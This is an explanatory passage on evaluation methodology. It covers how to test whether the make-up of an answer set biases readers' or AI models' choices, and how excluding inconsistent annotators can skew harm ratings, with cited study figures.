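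The most direct test of an artificial contrast is to repeat the question with a differently built set. The developer keeps one religious and one secular reply the same, changes the other two, and randomly assigns each reader to one version. Then the developer looks only at readers who chose one of the unchanged replies. If the share choosing the religious one differs between versions, the rest of the set influenced the result. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60%, the developer would need about 385 such readers per version.

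*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) reports a pre-registered test in which researchers added one option to questions for an AI decision model. On a set of banking questions, adding a near-copy of an existing option changed the model's top choice 15% of the time, and 31% of the time when the original choice was contested. Other added options changed it 5 to 6% of the time, or 14 to 16% on contested questions. The near-copies mostly took support from the options they resembled, as in the clone effect, and there was no attraction effect.

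Removing an option can also change how often the others are chosen. In *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a language model answered a survey question about the importance of family. Removing the answer "not at all important", which the model almost never chose, could lower the probability of "very important" from 84% to 75%. Developers who use language models as annotators should therefore run this check on them too.

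The test seems not to have been tried with human readers on AI replies. If the same people judge both versions, the developer also needs to know how often their judgments change when the set stays the same. About a third of judgments changed in the three-day test, so a similar rate of change between two different sets would not be evidence of an artificial contrast.

Removing inconsistent readers could itself introduce bias. In a dataset of harm ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues studied, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content as 13 points less harmful on average. Excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A developer who excludes such readers should report the results with and without them.
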